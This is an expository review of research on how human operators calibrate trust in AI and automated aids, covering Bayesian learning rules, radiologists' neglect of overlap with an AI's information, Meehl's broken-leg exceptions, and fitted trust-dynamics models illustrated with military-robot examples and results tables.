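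When an AI reports probabilities, a radiologist who ignores the overlap between her evidence and the AI's can adjust her judgment in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain condition and the AI gives this patient a probability of 0.30. Taken alone, that prediction is evidence for the condition, because it is three times the base rate. But suppose the radiologist sees clear signs of the condition on the X-ray and would have expected an AI looking at the same image to give about 0.80. The lower prediction should then make her less confident. If she treats it as separate evidence, she becomes more confident instead.

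The radiologists behaved roughly as if they were ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and their own. When the AI's probability was between 0.2 and 0.6, seeing it raised their estimates on average, though a calculation that accounted for the overlap would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues grouped the readings by how ignoring the overlap would affect someone.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in average error when radiologists saw the AI |
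|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, but no further than it should | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Moves the right way, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The gains in the top row and the losses in the other two almost cancel, so the AI had no average effect. The analysis assumes that the probabilities a radiologist reported without the AI capture all the information she had in common with it, which is hard to check. Agarwal and colleagues also leave open whether radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken picture of how the AI worked. Radiologists varied a great deal, and 48% of them improved on average when they saw the AI's predictions.

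People may not always neglect overlap. In the age experiment, a quasi-Bayesian rule that accounted for overlap fitted slightly better than one that ignored it, although both fitted worse than the inertial rule.

Theoretical work supports the more general point that a good machine can make decisions worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) identifies conditions under which people who misjudge how much the AI's information overlaps with their own would decide better without seeing an informative AI signal. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) treats a worker's awareness of the overlap separately from her trust in the AI. This matters for calibrated trust because an operator might know exactly how accurate a machine is and still decide badly because she doesn't know what information it used.

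### When the operator sees something decisive

An operator has reason to discount a machine that uses only information she already has. In the opposite case, she has decisive information that the machine lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in his 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction. A formula predicts that a man will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should overrule the formula, even if it is generally excellent.

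A broken leg can change either the operator's prior or the robot's false-alarm rate. Suppose the robot reports "threat" in a tidy street where the prior is 0.10, but the soldier has just watched engineers search every building and find nothing. Her prior falls to perhaps 0.001, and the report raises the probability of a threat only to 0.006. Suppose instead that she sees workers unloading fertiliser, which the robot's chemical sensor often mistakes for explosives. The prior stays at 0.10, but the false-alarm rate in this street might be 0.80 instead of 0.15. The likelihood ratio drops to 0.85 / 0.80, or 1.06, and the report raises the probability only to about 0.11. She doesn't need to trust the robot less elsewhere in either case.

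The danger is that people see broken-leg exceptions too often. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a later preface to Meehl's book, in which he cites a review of 136 studies that compared experts' judgement with mechanical prediction. The experts did better in at most 5% of them. If experts had usually been right when they saw an exception, they should have done better than that. However, these studies compare judgement and formulas over whole sets of cases, so they provide little evidence about the rare case in which the exception is as obvious as a broken leg.

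The radiologists' clinical histories were a milder example of this. A persistent cough can change the meaning of a shadow on an X-ray, and the AI did not have the patient's history. Access to the history reduced radiologists' average error by 4%, a small but real gain that the AI's prediction did not provide. Their judgement also contained information that the AI lacked. The AI scored 0.85 on a standard measure of how well a reader ranks diseased cases above healthy ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A statistical combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own scored 0.88.

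In the age experiment, the most certain participants moved furthest towards the AI's recommendation. They may have been right to, because a photograph of a stranger rarely settles whether she is 20 or 22, and the AI was more accurate than 98% of them. But operators should hold their ground when they see decisive evidence. Researchers could test whether they do by adding a few photographs with an unmistakable clue, such as a dated birthday cake. If participants still moved a third of the way towards a recommendation that the clue plainly refuted, anyone who relies on operators to catch the machine's errors would have a serious problem.

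## Whether trust follows the machine's record over time

An operator who works with a machine for weeks may learn whether many of its decisions were right. If her trust is calibrated, it will come to match this record. Participants in the convoy experiment had no such record, but in other experiments researchers told people the outcome after each decision and asked how much they now trusted the machine.

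### The Bayesian learning rule

Let p0 be a soldier's starting estimate of a robot's accuracy and S its strength, measured in decisions. An S of 10 means that she holds the estimate as firmly as if she had already seen ten decisions. After watching the robot for a while, her estimate should be

new estimate = (S × p0 + successes) / (S + trials)

With p0 = 0.7 and S = 10, she reasons as though the robot had already been right seven times out of ten. One failure lowers her estimate by 0.064, to seven out of eleven, while one success raises it by 0.027, to eight out of eleven.

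| Starting estimate | Strength (S) | Rise after a success | Fall after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 0.027 | 0.064 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.009 | 0.082 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 0.003 | 0.007 |

The soldier gives every outcome equal weight, but a failure still lowers her estimate of the robot's accuracy more than a success raises it, because she expects success. If her estimate is 70% and correct, seven small rises cancel out three larger falls. Researchers call the greater effect of failures "negativity bias", but it conflicts with Bayes' rule only if the fall is more than p / (1 − p) times the rise, where p is her current estimate. That ratio is 2.3 when p is 0.7.

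The rule also implies that the order of the outcomes doesn't affect the estimate, and that each new outcome changes the estimate less as the record grows. By the hundredth trial, a failure should lower an estimate of 0.7 by only 0.006. Both implications hold only if the machine's accuracy stays the same.

### Guo and Yang's model of trust ratings

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned a version of this rule into a model of trust ratings. It represents trust as a Beta distribution, a bell-like or lopsided curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Each success adds an amount ws to α, and each failure adds wf to β. The predicted trust rating is the average of the distribution:

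trust = α / (α + β)

If ws and wf are both 1, this is the learning rule, with S equal to the starting value of α + β. The model gives each person their own weights, so it can also describe people who do not learn as Bayesians. Someone who counts failures twice as heavily as successes will never reach the right level of trust. With an 80% accurate machine, for example, her trust will settle at about 0.67.

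"Bayesian" in the subtitle of Guo and Yang's paper refers to how they estimate the model's parameters for each person, starting from those of earlier participants, so a good fit does not show that the person reasons in a Bayesian way. According to *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021), the model's typical error was 0.072 when Guo and Yang tested it on data from 39 people who had worked with simulated drones. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues report in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (2023) that the model predicted trust better than two earlier ones. They add that it assumes the machine's ability stays constant and its successes and failures are immediately obvious.

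### Outcome bias and contrast effects

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) looked for influences on trust that the learning rule leaves out. They showed 75 people a series of pictures and then 40 pairs, each containing a picture from the series and a new one. Participants chose the picture they remembered, saw an automated aid's suggestion and gave a final answer. They then learned whether that answer was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

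| First answer | Aid's suggestion | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |

Trust followed the machine's record. After the last trial, it averaged 57 in the 70% group, 74 in the 80% group and 82 in the 90% group.

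Failures had a larger effect than successes, as in earlier studies. When both of a participant's answers were wrong, a failure by the aid lowered trust 2.6 times as much as a success raised it. When both were right, the ratio was 3.1. The learning rule gives these ratios for estimates of 0.72 and 0.76, which are close to the trust people reported. The asymmetry may therefore involve no bias, although this comparison treats trust ratings as probabilities and averages over people with different levels of trust.

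Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result rather than its quality. When participants had first answered correctly and the aid was wrong, they lost 5.0 points of trust if they switched to the aid's answer and 3.7 if they kept their own, even though the aid had made the same kind of error in both cases. Participants may have switched when they trusted the aid more and so had more trust to lose. Under the learning rule, however, this would explain the whole difference only if their trust had been about a third higher on those trials. When the aid was right, the final outcome made no significant difference to the change in trust.

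Yang and colleagues also found a contrast effect, in which people judged the aid against their own performance. A correct suggestion raised trust by 1.9 points when it corrected a participant's wrong first answer, but by 1.2 points when the participant had already been right. They found weaker evidence that an error by the aid lowered trust more when the participant's first answer had been right.

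Yang and colleagues regard both effects as departures from rationality, but the contrast effect has a reasonable explanation. A participant who gets a pair wrong has some evidence that it was hard. For example, a good aid might be right on 99% of easy pairs and 80% of hard ones, and a poor aid on 90% and 55%. A success on a hard pair would then multiply the odds that the aid is good by 1.45, compared with 1.10 for an easy pair. A failure would multiply them by 0.44 on a hard pair and by 0.10 on an easy one. A participant who reasoned this way would show the contrast effect in both directions. However, participants knew only that the aid was imperfect, so they could not tell whether it was also less accurate on the pairs they found hard.

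### Bayesian, disbelieving and oscillating users

These averages could hide quite different ways of learning. Chung and Yang had 130 participants rate their trust after each of 100 drone surveillance trials. A detector announced "Danger" or "Clear", and participants could check the photographs themselves, but this left less time for a tracking task. After each trial they learned whether the detector had been right. The researchers fitted Guo and Yang's model to each person, then grouped people by their average trust and by how much their ratings differed from the model.

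| | Bayesian | Disbelieving | Oscillating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 91 | 25 | 14 |
| Typical trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Typical error of the model | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.243 |
| Average weight of a success (ws) | 2.21 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Average weight of a failure (wf) | 1.88 | 6.48 | 0.07 |
| Followed the detector without checking | 42% | 18% | 40% |
| Total score | 1,082 | 963 | 1,087 |

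The model fitted the disbelievers almost as well as the "Bayesians", so the two groups differed mainly in how much they trusted the detector. The disbelievers began with low trust and, on average, gave a failure about 15 times the weight of a success, which no Bayesian would do if every outcome were equally informative. The Bayesian group weighted failures and successes nearly equally, as the learning rule requires. The oscillators' trust swung widely in ways that the detector's successes and failures did not explain.

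The disbelievers spent so much time checking photographs that they lost points on the tracking task, without getting significantly better at detecting threats. They also had the lowest expectations of automation beforehand, but they did not differ significantly in all-or-none thinking, the other half of the perfect automation schema. Chung and Yang predicted people's types correctly 70% of the time. Calling all 130 people Bayesian would have been right equally often, though it would have missed every disbeliever and oscillator.

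The detector's reliability ranged from 62% to 70% across groups, and the mix of types did not differ detectably between these levels. But reliability varied only because the researchers changed how many sites contained a threat. In every group, the detector caught 80% of threats and gave false alarms at 40% of harmless sites.

| Detector's reliability | Sites with a threat | "Danger" reports that were right | "Clear" reports that were right |
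|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 10 of 100 | 18% | 96% |
| 70% | 50 of 100 | 67% | 75% |

In the 62% group, a sensible person would have doubted nearly every "Danger" and believed nearly every "Clear". A single trust rating cannot reflect both judgments, so someone the researchers classed as a disbeliever might have learned the alarms' record very well.

### Gao and Lee's decision field model

A rival model describes trust as something that builds up and fades, without any calculation of probabilities. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, started from a psychological theory of choice. In decision field theory, a person's preference drifts as her attention moves between possible outcomes, and she decides when it crosses a threshold. Gao and Lee extended this to a series of linked decisions about whether to use automatic or manual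 control:

belief = previous belief + (machine's capability − previous belief) / b

trust = (1 − s) × previous trust + s × belief + noise

preference = trust − self-confidence

Here b is larger when the display makes the machine's capability harder to see, and s sets how quickly trust adjusts to belief. The operator's self-confidence develops as trust does, but from her experience of manual control. She switches to manual control when her preference for automation falls below −θ and back to automation when it rises above θ.

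In this model, each new observation closes the same fraction of the gap between belief and capability, whether the operator has used the machine for an hour or a year. If that fraction is 1/11, a failure lowers an estimate of 0.7 by 0.064 on both the first trial and the hundredth. The drop on the first trial is the same as in the Bayesian example, but the drop on the hundredth is about ten times the Bayesian amount. Recent events therefore count for more than old ones, and the order of successes and failures matters.

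Trust also lags behind belief. If a fault lowers an operator's belief from 0.9 to 0.5 and s is 0.5, her trust falls to 0.7, then 0.6, then 0.55, even though she has learned nothing new since the fault. A Bayesian's trust would drop to 0.5 at once, because an operator who can foresee that evidence she already has will lower her trust should lower it immediately.

The threshold, θ, makes operators slower to switch between automatic and manual control. Gao and Lee set θ at 0.27 for one of their conditions. An operator with a self-confidence of 0.70 would then keep using the automation until her trust fell below 0.43, and would not return to it until her trust rose above 0.97. Two operators with the same beliefs could therefore behave differently because one had already switched. A Bayesian operator would switch whenever her trust crossed 0.70 in either direction, unless switching took time or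 effort.

Operators can observe some machines' capability only while using them. In Gao and Lee's model, an operator who switches off such a machine drifts back towards her initial belief about it, while a Bayesian would keep the belief she held when she switched it off.

Gao and Lee tested the model on an earlier experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant. Faults affected automatic control in some trials and manual control in others, and grew larger over ten trials. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in how much operators used the automation. It also reproduced their habit of spending a whole trial in one mode, which a model without a threshold could not do.

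The fit is weaker evidence than these percentages suggest, because the researchers chose the model's settings partly by fitting them to the same data. An operator who followed Bayes' rule and knew that faults came and went would also give recent trials more weight. Even a slow recovery of trust after a fault is consistent with Bayes' rule, because every later success is new evidence. Trust that kept falling after the machine had returned to normal would be much harder to reconcile with the rule.

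### Learning an AI's accuracy in three tasks

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked participants for probabilities because trust ratings leave doubt about what people believe. Their 240 US participants used the same simulated AI assistant for three tasks, in varying orders. The assistant was right 30% of the time at checking grammar, 60% at planning travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. In each of ten trials per task, participants chose whether to let the AI answer, learned the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

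To find each person's S, the researchers asked before each task what the person would believe after one correct answer and after one incorrect answer. For a Bayesian, these two estimates differ by 1 / (S + 1). Estimates of 73% and 64%, for example, differ by nine points, which implies an S of about 10.

Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. The slope of actual against Bayesian changes was 0.52 among participants whose answers to the advance questions made sense, and between 0.47 and 0.49 in the other analyses. Because the benchmark came largely from participants' own forecasts, the shortfall may mean either that they learned too slowly or that they overestimated how much one outcome would affect them.

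People who were more inclined to trust automation started with higher estimates, by 8.4 percentage points for each point on a five-point scale of propensity to trust. The Bayesian account allows for such differences in the starting estimate, p0. If S is 10, half of the difference should remain after ten trials, and more if people learn too slowly.

People also carried beliefs from one task to the next. When their estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was about three points higher. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational because the tasks were unrelated, and here it did mislead people. But the same system performed all three tasks, so someone who thinks a system that is good at one task tends to be good at others has a reason to carry over part of her estimate.

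### What unchanged reports can show

Learning at half speed could mean that everyone responds weakly to every outcome or that people often do not respond at all. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the same 7,200 trials to separate these possibilities. Participants did not change their estimate on 67.3% of trials. The slope against the Bayesian benchmark was 0.494 overall but 0.949 when estimates changed, so an average of one half describes few individual responses.

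Biswas and colleagues treat the 0.949 as a description of the data and not as a measure of learning, because it covers only the estimates that changed. Selecting those estimates removes every case in which someone failed to respond, so they are not a fair sample of how people learn and do not show that people learn almost perfectly whenever they learn.

An unchanged estimate is also ambiguous, because the participant may have learned nothing or her belief may have shifted too little for her to bother moving the slider. A Bayesian with a strong starting belief would often leave the slider in place too, since with an S of 100 a failure lowers an estimate of 0.7 by less than one percentage point.

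Rounding can also leave estimates unchanged, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A Bayesian whose belief should rise by 2.7 points after a success, but who reports only multiples of ten, would leave most reports unchanged and occasionally jump by ten. Her average movement would still be about right, while participants' average was half of what it should have been. If participants were reluctant to move the slider until their belief had changed a great deal, that could explain both the unchanged estimates and the small average movement, because a ten-trial task might end before they moved it.

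Many of the unchanged estimates appear to have been inaccurate. People who never changed an estimate in all 30 trials saw outcomes about as surprising as other people did, but by the end of a task their estimates were 29.5 points away from the AI's actual accuracy on average, compared with 21.1 for everyone else. People were also more likely to change an estimate when the outcome was further from what they had expected, so they did not leave estimates unchanged at random.

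The researchers also tried to identify how each person learned. A model in which the estimate never changes best described 233 of 656 ten-trial sequences. But when they simulated sequences from that model, their method identified it correctly only 60% of the time, and it identified most of the other models far less often. Ten trials are too few to say with confidence that a particular person does not learn.

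### Learning when the machine is wrong

The models described so far keep a single estimate for each machine or task, but an operator needs to know which reports to doubt. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn this from an AI's stated confidence. In each of 50 trials, 200 people watched moving dots of different colours, then saw which colour the AI judged most common and how confident it said it was. They said whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer.

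The colours were equally common, so looking at the dots didn't help. The AI was right half of the time in every group, so knowing its overall accuracy didn't help either. To do better than chance, people had to learn what the AI's stated confidence meant, which differed between groups. In the standard group, the AI was usually right when it stated more than 50% confidence. The cut-off was 75% for an overconfident AI and 25% for an underconfident one. In the reversed group, the AI was probably wrong when it stated high confidence.

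| Meaning of the AI's confidence | Correct in first ten trials | Correct in last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People quickly learned to correct for an AI that was too sure or not sure enough, but 44% of the reversed group failed to learn, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the others. Li and Steyvers explain the results with a model in which people convert the AI's confidence into their own:

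log-odds that the AI is right = b + w × log-odds of its stated confidence

Here b is a person's general trust in the AI, and w is how much its stated confidence affects her. After each trial, both move by a share of the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what she expected. In the reversed group, successful learners ended with an average w of −2.15, so they treated high confidence as a warning. The others ended near zero. They had apparently stopped relying on the AI's stated confidence but had not learned that it was reversed.

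This model's learning rates stay fixed, so it resembles Gao and Lee's account more than the Bayesian rule. However, the researchers did not compare it with a Bayesian learner, who would also be slow to accept a reversed scale if she started out almost certain that higher confidence meant higher accuracy. The experiment shows that people can learn to tell when a machine is wrong, at least when they see a single labelled number and get immediate feedback.

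A soldier has a harder task because the relevant cues are scattered around the street and nobody tells her which ones matter. If she kept a separate record for each kind of report in each kind of street, she could reach the right level of trust without using Bayes' rule. With the robot that is 85% accurate, she would eventually notice that only 39% of its "threat" reports in tidy streets were right.

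But such a record grows slowly, because reports that contradict the cues are rare. In 20 tidy streets where 10% contain a threat, the robot would report "threat" only about four times. If the soldier started with an estimate of 0.85 and an S of 10, those four reports would typically lower her trust in the next one only to about 0.72. An operator who relied on counting alone would therefore spend most of a patrol trusting the machine too much in the streets where it contradicted what she saw.

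The operator's record of the robot's accuracy would also have gaps. She searches after a "threat" report and finds out whether it was right. After a "safe" report she drives on, and she learns that it was wrong only if a missed bomb explodes. Otherwise, she can only compare the report with how dangerous the street looks.
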